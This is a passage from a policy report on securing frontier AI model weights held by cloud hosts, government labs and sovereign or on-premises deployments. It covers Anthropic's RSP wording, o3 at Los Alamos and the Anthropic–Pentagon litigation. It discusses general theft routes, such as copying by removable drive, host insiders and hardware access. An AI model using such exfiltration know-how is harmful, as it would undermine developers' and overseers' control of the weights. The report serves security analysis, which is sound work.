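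This is a persuasive account of the risk, and Habryka largely accepted it. He said that not defending against major American competitors was a fine decision, but complained that nobody could learn of it from the policy, in which Anthropic listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it would stop.

### Whether a host's staff are insiders

Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic and, at most, its contractors. The text supports him fairly well. Anthropic attached the footnote on insiders to the words "internal employees" and referred to employees again when explaining the May change. Habryka had also asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and said he had met nobody outside Anthropic who found the broader reading natural. Claude and Gemini agreed with him too, though a chatbot's opinion of a contract may not count for much.

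Karnofsky read "insider" more broadly and pointed to a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support him. He thought the category was natural because anyone with authorized access is hard to defend against, whoever employs them, and the developer has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. Usage elsewhere doesn't settle the matter. A participant in the thread searched RAND's 2024 report for the word and found support for both readings. Anthropic's requirement that partners have protections against insider threats shows that it thought of hosts as having insiders. But requiring protection against people who were entirely out of scope would be strange, unless Anthropic meant only basic insider threats.

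The number of people Anthropic was declining to defend against depends on which reading is used. Habryka estimated that the broad reading made 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders. He and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it would meet the definition, and that he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. If 50 to 100 people inside Anthropic qualified and fewer outside did, the total would be under 200.

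Karnofsky was counting people whom Anthropic had allowed to handle weights, while Habryka was counting people who could get at the machines, because Anthropic's policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights". When Habryka pressed the point, Karnofsky said that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the policy was worded differently.

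That admission made Anthropic's position harder to defend. If a sophisticated insider is anyone who can reach the machines, the exclusion covers the hosts' executives and data center managers, but also a very large number of people whom readers assumed Anthropic was guarding against. If the term means only people with permission to handle the weights, the group is small, but the exclusion doesn't cover a data center manager without that permission. Such a manager who steals the weights on an executive's orders is then part of a corporate espionage team, and Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against those.

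Karnofsky's remaining defense was that such people would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, though he said he was not personally confident of this. Habryka believed it would not be difficult, but he was not certain either. The dispute now depended on how well Amazon's and Google's machines protect the weights from the companies themselves, rather than on the meaning of "insider", and neither man could demonstrate how strong that protection was.

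Habryka considered one more interpretation, in which the hosts' chief executives counted as having authorized access because Anthropic could hardly use their machines otherwise. He found it absurd, because Anthropic would then have no complaint if the head of a rival laboratory downloaded Claude to study its design. Karnofsky answered that an attacker can be outside the standard's scope and still cause what Anthropic would treat as a security incident, and Habryka conceded the distinction. The exchange ended with Habryka 75% confident that a neutral third party would prefer his reading and Karnofsky unconvinced, though "not confident either".

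Another participant noticed a problem that exists even if every executive is trustworthy. Criminal hackers commonly break in by taking over the account of someone who already has access. If Anthropic does not defend against people with high-level access, it is unclear how it can be highly protected against criminals who impersonate them. The same reasoning applies to a host's administrators, however "insider" is defined.

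### Could a host do it, and would it?

The strongest technical objection to Habryka came from a commenter who used Amazon as an example of a competent cloud company. Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software underneath its rented servers, gives no employee, however senior, a way to read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. On this view, Habryka wrongly assumed that anyone with physical access to a server can also get at the data on it.

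Habryka replied that security researchers have a very long record of breaking into hardware when they have unlimited access to it. He guessed that a "mildly sophisticated" team could read the weights from the median rack that runs Claude. The commenter makes a good case that the controls would stop a lone technician, but a weaker one that they would stop the company, because the people who design and update the controls also take orders from executives. A system that keeps Amazon out of its customers' machines also doesn't necessarily keep Amazon out of its own machines, such as those that run Claude on Bedrock.

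Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of stealing the weights, and roughly a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He did not derive these estimates from data. He thought such a theft would be enormous but not unprecedented, and compared it to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

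Max Hodak, who argued with him on Twitter, put the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers at about zero. Getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain, he said, and executives would go to prison. Habryka answered with a scenario in which the bet might pay. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, that stealing Claude's weights makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is then

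0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03

or 3% of the company's value. At a 10% chance of discovery, the theft loses money on average if discovery would cost more than 30% of the company's value. Microsoft might survive a scandal for less than that. But the calculation leaves out the executive who would have to give the order, who would personally risk prison for a gain that goes mostly to shareholders. It also depends on Claude being much better than whatever Microsoft could license legally. Habryka himself agreed that the bet did not look good at the time, and his 6% seems high for the companies as they were in 2025. His scenario becomes more plausible as the best models become more valuable, which Karnofsky had allowed for as well.

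### What became of the promise

Habryka suggested three changes, in order of preference: adding an explicit exception for major compute providers to the policy, replacing the word "insider", or defining it. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the passage. He also said the episode had added to his doubts about including so much specific detail in the policy.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has no list of attackers, definition of an insider or clause on third-party environments. Anthropic says it now finds specific lists of controls too rigid for future models. The policy does commit the company to "maintain or improve on" its existing ASL-3 protections. It also requires a senior official to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for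 consistency with the policy.

The new policy does address hosts indirectly, in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, developers should be able to withstand the strongest plausible thieves, probably with security at about RAND's SL4. It makes an exception for companies subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime, saying they "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Under such a regime, Google could host Claude without counting as a potential thief. Anthropic also wants developers at that stage to guard against "malicious employees and other insiders", which fits Karnofsky's broad reading better than the 2025 text did. It does not commit to following these recommendations if other developers do not.

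Besides the RSP, Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In its announcement, Anthropic said the framework covers the protection of model weights but did not mention hosts or their staff. The framework has legal force and the RSP remains voluntary, so a clear statement about hosts would matter more in the framework than it did in the old policy. Anthropic is a little more specific about contracts. According to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), vendors that host its data or infrastructure must maintain a documented security program, undergo independent audits and hold recognized certifications.

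Anthropic kept the list of attackers in the periodic risk reports it introduced with the rewrite. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), from February, still counts controls against weight theft among Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's second report, from August, still includes corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 covers and still excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of previously unknown flaws. It adds that no frontier developer can currently stop attackers that capable. Both phrases that Habryka and Karnofsky could not reconcile are therefore still in use nine months after the argument.

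According to ai.rud.is's summary of the August report, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect, partly because new computing capacity keeps arriving from providers whose security is unevenly developed. The report lists ten of Anthropic's controls, including one that restricts where in the cloud anyone may store sensitive files. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six.

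### Promising what another company must deliver

Habryka had the better case on the wording. A reader of version 2.2 would not have guessed that "internal employees" included Amazon's executives, and Karnofsky could not explain the phrase that mattered most. Karnofsky was probably right about the danger in 2025, when a theft by a host would have added little to the weapons risk that ASL-3 existed to reduce. It is still unknown whether Anthropic broke its policy, because that depends on the layout of particular data centers and the terms of particular contracts, which Anthropic keeps confidential. It has some reason to do so, since details that would reassure the public would also help a thief.

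Any developer that sells through hosts depends on security it only partly controls. Anthropic can decide how its own employees get access to weights, and it can require a host to use equivalent controls and submit to audits, but it can't order Amazon's guards to refuse Amazon's executives. When it promised to be protected against a class of attackers everywhere, it was vouching for companies that compete with it, using evidence that comes largely from those companies. It has to do the same for each new host.

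To make a more careful promise, the developer could commit to what it will demand of hosts and how it will check, and say separately that it relies on contracts, reputation and criminal law to deter the host's own leadership. Those are real deterrents against a listed American company, but they would do much less against a government that holds the weights on its own network and can decide for itself what the law permits.

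## Government installations: Los Alamos and classified military networks

In the clearest public case of a developer giving a government its weights, OpenAI put a copy of its o3 model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, in 2025. The supercomputer is on a network with no connection to the internet. Other commercial models run on the US military's classified networks, through cloud companies and contractors. A government host has armed guards and vetted staff that few commercial data centers can match, but it can also shut the developer out. In 2026, the Pentagon argued in court that a developer's remaining influence over its model was itself a security risk.

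### How o3 reached Los Alamos

On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before they answer, on its newest supercomputer, Venado. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) adds that the company would work with Microsoft on the deployment. OpenAI also promised to review how the laboratories used the model for nuclear security, and to have researchers with security clearances advise on safety. Neither announcement explains how the weights would be guarded.

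According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026), an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. OpenAI and the laboratory did not mention the delivery in their announcements, so this account relies on Vox's reporting. A file of about a terabyte fits on one drive, so the briefcases may have held spare copies, or pieces of the file that were unusable on their own.

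Accounts differ on when Venado moved to the classified network. In mid-May 2025, *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) described what the machine would do "as it moves to a classified network", which suggests the move was under way. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 after moving "earlier this year". Vox puts the move in August. The laboratory's two statements are consistent if the move took place between May and some time before late August. Vox may have used the date of the announcement or the date o3 went into service on the new network.

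The order of events affects whether o3's weights were ever on a machine with a less protected connection. If Vox's dates are right, they could have been on one for about three months. If the laboratory's dates are right, the move had probably begun before or around the time the briefcases arrived, so such a period is less likely or would have been shorter.

Scientists at all three laboratories now use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use a chatbot. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Los Alamos has about 18,000 employees, but the number with access to o3 is not public. Most users can presumably query the model but not open the weights file. The smaller group that administers Venado and its storage matters most for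 the risk of theft.

Much less is public about what the laboratory has installed since. In August 2025, it planned another AI machine for 2026. Vox then reported that two machines, Mission and Vision, would debut in the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and one for less classified science. In July 2026, the NNSA (2026), which runs the US nuclear weapons program, said it expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Only a first server with the new processors was due that summer, for testing.

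None of these announcements mentions an OpenAI model newer than o3 on Venado, though the NNSA's (2025) version of the August 2025 news refers to "models" in the plural. If o3 is still the newest model there, the laboratory is far behind the GPT-6 models that OpenAI now sells. Scientists will want to replace an old model because it is less useful to them, even though it is also less valuable to a thief. Unless the laboratory accepts an outdated model, each upgrade will require another delivery of more valuable weights.

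### What an air gap removes

An air gap stops theft over the internet. A hacker abroad cannot log in to Venado, and malicious software on the machine would have no outside connection for sending out a terabyte of data. The copy is also outside any cloud company's control plane, so a stolen administrator account at Microsoft or Amazon would not give a thief access to Los Alamos. This is close to complete protection against most attackers in the lower half of RAND's scale, who work remotely and look for easy targets.

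The air gap surrounds a network, however, and more people may be inside it than the term suggests. Livermore is near San Francisco and Sandia is in Albuquerque, so their researchers presumably reach Venado over classified links. Someone who got into the network at one laboratory would still need administrator rights on Venado to take the weights, but would already be past the air gap.

Cleared staff are the most obvious remaining risk. Background checks make it less likely that an employee is working for someone else, but they cannot rule it out. Edward Snowden had a clearance when he took classified files from the National Security Agency in 2013.

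Removable drives are a problem because an air-gapped network depends on them. Software and data have to come in by hand, so people carrying storage devices are part of normal work. A portable drive that writes one gigabyte per second would need

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per second = 1,000 seconds

or about 17 minutes, to copy a terabyte. A facility can block the ports, search people at the door and require two people for any copying, and a nuclear weapons laboratory probably does some or all of this. These are rules and locks that staff must maintain, though, and a colleague who is trusted to handle drives is the person best placed to get around them.

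During delivery, the weights could be stolen or lost because they are outside both the developer's building and the laboratory's. Armed guards deter robbery, and encryption makes a lost briefcase harmless if the key travels separately (whether OpenAI did this is not public). The step before the trip, when someone at the developer exports the complete weights to portable storage, may be harder to secure. A careful developer would otherwise want to make such an export impossible, and once a procedure for it exists, an insider can try to misuse it. After the trip, someone has to erase the drives or lock them up.

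Maintenance also brings people and parts across the air gap. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Venado around Nvidia's chips, and machines of this size need regular repairs. A failed storage drive may still contain readable weights, so the laboratory has to destroy it or keep it. Los Alamos faces the same problem on a larger scale when it retires a machine, which now happens after about three to five years, according to Vox.

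### What the developer can no longer do

A developer that serves its own model can check records of who opens the weights file and look for unusual copying. On a closed network, the host keeps those records. OpenAI researchers with security clearances may be able to see some of them, but only under conditions the government sets. If someone stole the copy on Venado, OpenAI would probably learn of it from the government or from seeing its model turn up elsewhere.

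Updates also have to be carried in by hand, which delays both improvements to the model and fixes for security flaws in the software that runs it. A developer can fix its own servers within hours of finding a flaw, but an air-gapped site stays exposed until someone brings in the fix and the host approves it. Fewer attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime because the site has no outside connection, but an insider still could.

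The developer also cannot revoke the copy by withholding the encryption key, because an air-gapped machine has to store the key itself. The developer could supply software that stops working after a fixed date unless it receives a new key, but a nuclear laboratory would have good reason to refuse a tool that might shut down. Such a timer would not stop a thief, who could run the stolen weights with other software.

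The remaining safeguard is the contract, which can require the government to delete the weights when the agreement ends. But the developer has no independent way to check that every backup is gone. The Los Alamos agreement's end-of-term requirements are not public.

### Which models run on military networks

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept later obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a lawsuit. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes, which became the basis of the AI tools now used across the Pentagon's classified networks.

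Anthropic had a head start. US intelligence and defense agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon reached these models through "partner platforms". One partner was the software contractor Palantir, which had announced in late 2024 that it would offer Claude to defense and intelligence agencies on Amazon's cloud. The deployment therefore involved at least Palantir, Amazon and the government as well as Anthropic. It is not publicly known which of them held the keys to the weights.

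The Pentagon sorts its cloud networks by impact level. Levels 4 and 5 hold sensitive but unclassified information, Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, and Level 7 is for more highly classified work. In May 2026, the Pentagon agreed with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection to put their AI on Levels 6 and 7, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) counted eight companies and noted that Anthropic was not among them.

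Two of these companies, Microsoft and Amazon, also host other developers' models, so a single deployment may fall under two of the agreements. The announcements do not show which cloud holds which weights. The Pentagon keeps networks of different classification apart, so a developer that serves unclassified, secret and more highly classified users probably needs at least three copies of its weights for the Pentagon alone.

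What the developers have disclosed about control after handover varies a good deal.

| Deployment | Route | Developer's control afterward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at Los Alamos | Weights delivered by hand to the laboratory's own machine | Reviews uses and advises through cleared researchers |
| OpenAI on the Pentagon's classified networks | Cloud only, cloud company not named | Runs and updates its own safety filters, with cleared staff involved |
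| Claude Gov | Partner platforms, including Palantir's | Contract terms only |
| Google and SpaceX on classified networks | Agreements of May 2026 | Not public |

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI published parts of its Pentagon agreement on February 28, 2026, and added to them on March 2. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the military may use the models for all lawful purposes, within limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI deploys the models only in a cloud, not on "edge devices" (hardware in the field, such as a drone's computer). It runs its own safety system and can update the system's classifiers, which are programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the government, and the company can end the contract if the government breaks it.

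OpenAI wrote these terms to control what the military does with its models. It does not discuss theft of the weights, but some of the terms should help prevent it. An enemy could capture a model installed in a drone, whereas a cloud deployment keeps the copies in a limited number of guarded buildings. Cleared staff inside may also notice a problem that outsiders would miss. But the ability to update a filter does not let OpenAI recall the weights, and OpenAI does not explain how it would check that the copies were gone if it ended the contract.

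OpenAI presents cloud-only deployment as an important safeguard about nine months after it delivered o3 in briefcases to a government supercomputer at Los Alamos. The two customers want different things, and running a model on a weapons laboratory's supercomputer is very different from running it on a drone. Still, the company seems to decide case by case how much control to give up.

The government may also want models trained to refuse fewer requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected this language and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours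 later. A version trained to refuse less would be a separate file, and its theft would be more dangerous because the thief would have fewer safeguards to remove.

### What Anthropic can see and change

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced the most detailed public evidence on this question. The company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In early March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. The Pentagon justified the designations partly by citing the fear that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during military operations.

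Anthropic answered that it had no means of doing so. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, wrote in a March filing that the company had never been able to make Claude stop working, change how it functions or shut off access (quoted in *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). In April, Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into a deployed model, no technical ability to control it and no kill switch, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It also pointed out that the Pentagon could test each model before deploying it.

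The California court accepted this account on August 27, when it ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had backed away from claiming that Anthropic had backdoor access, and the court found that the company "undisputedly lacks any such access". Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores each prompt for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic also cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model, and it can enforce its two limits only through the contract. The court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the narrower of the two laws' definitions of a supply-chain risk.

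On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon had cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority answered the argument about kill switches by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude through training in every new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". In the majority's view, Anthropic's good intentions made no difference because the law covers manipulation of a product whatever the motive. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law required deceptive or subversive acts, and that an openly stated contract limit was neither. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) records that Anthropic asked for a rehearing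 on October 13 and that the case was still open in November.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The courts applied different definitions, and the Washington court wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition. They barely disagree on the technical facts. Anthropic cannot access or change a copy that is already running, but it decides what goes into the next version, and a customer that wants current models has to keep accepting new versions.

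### Why a locked-out developer cannot check its weights

Anthropic cited its lack of access in its defense, but that lack of access also leaves it unable to protect its property. If it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, it probably cannot see whether someone has copied the model's weights either. The remedies would be to send the developer access records or to use keys that expire unless the developer renews them. A government that fears interference could easily see a renewable key as a kill switch, and under the September ruling a developer that insisted on such a key might face legal risk.

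However, the Pentagon does not reject all continuing access by developers. By OpenAI's account, it agreed to let that company run and update filters inside a classified deployment, which is more technical control than Anthropic ever had. OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic had not, so the dispute seems to have been about who decides how the military uses a model. A compromise on security may be possible. The developer's cleared staff could inspect records of who copied the weights without any power to stop the model, so military commanders would have little to fear from the inspections.

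Removing a model raises the same difficulty. On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, which would have meant by September 2. The California court noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help take Claude off the Pentagon's systems if it wanted another supplier. But the company could not check those systems for remaining copies, and would have to rely on assurances from the Pentagon and partners such as Palantir. Meanwhile, the court found, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model in sensitive contexts, so the government could be receiving new weights while removing the old ones.

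### Safer or weaker than a commercial data center

A classified site is almost certainly safer against criminals and hobbyists. They depend on internet connections, stolen passwords and mistakes in widely used software, and an air gap removes most of their opportunities. The site also keeps out the ordinary visitors, tenants and contractors who pass through commercial buildings. RAND also assumes that government-grade hosting is better than standard hosting when it advises using GovCloud at SL3.

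How well a government installation protects model weights from a host company's own executives depends on who runs the machines. The theft that Habryka imagined would be hard at Los Alamos, where the guards and administrators do not work for a cloud company. It is more plausible in a classified cloud that Amazon or Microsoft operates for the government. The staff there have clearances, and stealing from a classified system carries far heavier penalties, but the company still designs and maintains the machines. Cloud contractors have also made serious security mistakes on government systems.

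Protection against foreign intelligence services is difficult to judge. Governments have spent decades defending classified networks against these services, and they have counterintelligence officers and legal powers that no company has. But the services were already trying to get into places like Los Alamos for nuclear secrets before any model arrived, and an agent recruited for those secrets might also be able to reach the weights. The security rules at such a site exist to protect the government's information, and a commercial model benefits mostly from being stored next to it. A copy there is probably better protected than one in an ordinary cloud region, but no one has publicly tested whether it would withstand the top-priority state operations that define SL5.

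The developer has no technical protection against the government that owns the site. Officials with control of the machine could copy the weights, study them or train the refusals out of them, and an air gap would keep the developer from noticing. There is no public evidence that the US government has done any of this, and it has a reason not to, since it needs the developer's cooperation to get the next model. But it has shown that it is prepared to use the law as leverage. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. A company might well prefer its own government to have that power over its weights rather than a foreign one, so it may be reasonable for an American developer to accept that risk when selling to the Pentagon, but this reasoning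 doesn't apply to sales to other states.

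## Sovereign clouds and models installed on customers' premises

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service under one state's legal control, and it is meant to prevent foreign governments from reading its data or shutting it down. The main buyers are European governments and regulated companies such as banks. Cloud companies have begun adding AI models to these services, and Google also sells its Gemini models for use on machines on a customer's premises. Sellers say much more about where the customer's data will stay than about where the model will be. Of the main commercial offers, only Google's clearly puts a closed model's weights on machines that customers own.

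### Why customers want local control

Some customers first consider the rules about where their data may go. A hospital that must keep patient records in the country cannot send them to a model abroad. The Dutch bank that barred Claude in Microsoft Foundry had a similar objection, because Microsoft offered no European processing zone.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can make an American company hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Frankfurt. A European ministry that keeps its data in its own country may therefore also want a local operator, or encryption keys that the American company does not hold.

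Other customers worry more about losing the service. In May 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft said it had never cut off services to the court. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act also requires banks to prepare for such a loss with exit plans for important technology suppliers.

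Chirag Dekate, an analyst at Gartner, told TechTarget in 2025 that companies unwilling to use a model through the cloud had been limited to open ones, such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* that Marianne Janik, a Google vice president for northern Europe, told a Brussels summit that customers would no longer have to choose between advanced AI and control.

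Local control of a cloud shields the customer's data from a foreign government, but if the operator holds a model's weights, it also exposes them to the local government, which matters more to the developer than to the customer. An operator in Germany, for example, is harder for the US government to compel but easier for the German government.

### Keeping data in a country and keeping weights there

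A provider can store a customer's conversations in Germany and still send every question to a model in Virginia. If it also promises to process the questions in Germany, it needs a copy of the weights there. Sellers call both "sovereign", so whether a provider needs weights in the country depends on exactly what it has promised.

| What the seller promises | Does it put weights in the country? |
|---|---|
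| To store data in the country | Not necessarily |
| To process requests in the country | Yes, at least one copy |
| To have a local company operate the service | Only if the model runs inside the service and the operator does not call it from elsewhere |
| To keep the model working with no outside connection | Yes, along with everything needed to decrypt them |

Google lets customers of its sovereign cloud, or their local partners, keep the root encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure, according to 葉. This prevents Google, and any court that gives Google orders, from reading the customer's data, but it doesn't prevent the customer or the partner from reading Gemini's weights. To protect the weights, Google would have to keep a different set of keys away from both of them.

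### Gemini on customers' own machines

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud software that runs in other organizations' buildings, in either a connected or an air-gapped form. Google made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped form in August 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) listed Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro among the models. Early customers included three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecom company KDDI, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. Gemini on the connected form entered public preview on September 3, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025).

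To use the connected form, a customer buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs, built exactly to Google's specification, and a Google technician installs the software. Google then manages the software and the customer maintains the hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines, and Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* states that these protect model weights as well as prompts. AWS was less explicit about Mantle, promising protection only for customer data.

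The server must also keep proving to Google, over the internet, that it is running approved software. If contact is lost for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down and stay down until it returns, according to Google Cloud. Google presents this as a security check, but it could also shut down the model by not responding. A bank that buys this version keeps its data in the building but loses the model if its internet connection fails for an hour. The documentation lists only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller of the two that Google offered in 2025.

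For the air-gapped version, staff download the platform's software elsewhere, carry it in on a portable drive and check that nobody has altered it, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Google, a partner or both can run the site, and the customer can set citizenship and security clearance requirements for the operators, as Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes. Who has administrative access to the weights therefore varies by site.

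How Google protects the weights at these sites is less clear. Dell advertises that models and data on its Gemini servers stay encrypted from system memory to GPU memory. Google does not explain in its overview of the air-gapped product how it guards Gemini's weights there or whether it can disable them. Like OpenAI at Los Alamos, it cannot recall a disconnected copy remotely. It can refuse to supply new versions, which customers seem to want. In October 2026 Google added support for more models and a search tool that lets defense and intelligence users query their own text, audio and video with Gemini (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*).

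### A sealed server

The most detailed account of an air-gapped Gemini machine comes from Cirrascale, a San Diego cloud company that sells one. According to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale began a preview in April 2026 and expected general availability in June or July. Each customer gets at least one dedicated server, either in Cirrascale's data center or on the customer's premises. Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, stressed that either his company or the customer owns the hardware and that the machine is "completely outside of Google."

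Driggers says the model exists only in volatile memory, so "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone." If someone tampers with the encryption features, the server shuts down, records a violation and won't work again until it has gone back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To install a new version of Gemini, the customer briefly connects the server to Google over a private line. Customers who can never allow a connection get a new server with the new model, and Cirrascale removes and erases the old server.

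This is a clever answer to the developer's problem, because the machine enforces Google's rules without contacting Google. But if the model exists only in volatile memory, as Driggers describes, a power cut would leave an air-gapped customer with no model until somebody reconnected the server or brought another. That would be a serious weakness in a machine meant for banks and governments. The server may instead keep an encrypted copy on its drives and lose only the readable one. This fits better with the specification for Google's connected version, which has six large drives, totaling about 92 terabytes, for the data of the virtual machines that serve Gemini. Cirrascale's server may work differently.

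If an encrypted copy stays on the drives, its safety depends on how well the chips protect the key. The owner of a server in a private basement can work on it unobserved for as long as they like. Driggers has an obvious interest in calling the machine secure, and VentureBeat had little evidence beyond his word.

### A local operator and a year without Google

Google also plans an arrangement that would give a local company much more power. In November 2026 it announced that it would add Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that runs in data centers operated mainly by local partners. According to 葉, the operator can keep the service running for up to 12 months after losing all contact with Google, and can block software updates in extreme cases. Google has not given a launch date, and it has warned partners that each deployment in strictly regulated countries such as France will need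 its own approval.

It is uncertain whether the 12 months will apply to Gemini as well as to the rest of the platform. If they do, the partner will have a working copy of the weights, and whatever it needs to restart the model, for a year in which Google can't see or change anything. Encryption could still keep the partner's staff from reading the weights. The power to block updates is also a risk to the developer, because it can be used to block security fixes.

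### What Amazon and OpenAI offer in Europe

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany, is physically and logically separate from the company's other regions, according to Constellation Research's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud available with EU AWS Local Zones on deck*. Amazon plans to extend it to Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal. AWS offers Bedrock there, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Claude and GPT are available, because AWS can offer the service without most of its models.

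According to Fröhlich and Söldner in *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, the models Amazon has announced for the coming months are its own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI. Nova 2 Lite is closed, but Amazon both developed it and runs the machines, so its weights stay inside one company, which can also withdraw the model. European customers get a separate cloud and local processing but still depend on an American owner.

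Open-weight models are already public, so their weights don't need protecting from theft. They also nearly solve the problem of continuity. If Amazon left Europe, a ministry could run the same model on other hardware, provided the license allowed it and chips were available. A version that the customer has trained further on its own documents may still need guarding, because it can reveal parts of them. The drawback of open-weight models is that the strongest models are closed, so customers who insist on independence have to accept weaker ones.

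OpenAI may put closed weights in a sovereign cloud in Germany, but the public description of the plan doesn't make this clear. In September 2025, the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public employees planned for 2026 (SAP, 2025). It would run on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's Azure technology. SAP also promised more GPUs to meet demand, according to TechRadar's *Germany is getting its own sovereign version of OpenAI*.

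The GPUs suggest that SAP expects to run models in Germany, since it would hardly need them to pass requests on to OpenAI, though it could instead use them for its other AI services. If OpenAI's closed models do run on them, the weights will be on machines that SAP's subsidiary operates, outside both OpenAI's facilities and Microsoft's ordinary cloud. It is not public who would hold the keys or whether OpenAI could shut the copy down.

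### Apple's models in Google's data centers

Early in 2026, the press expected Google to put one of the most valuable closed models in Apple's data centers. According to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, Apple was to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, modified for Apple's servers. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up about 1.2 terabytes.

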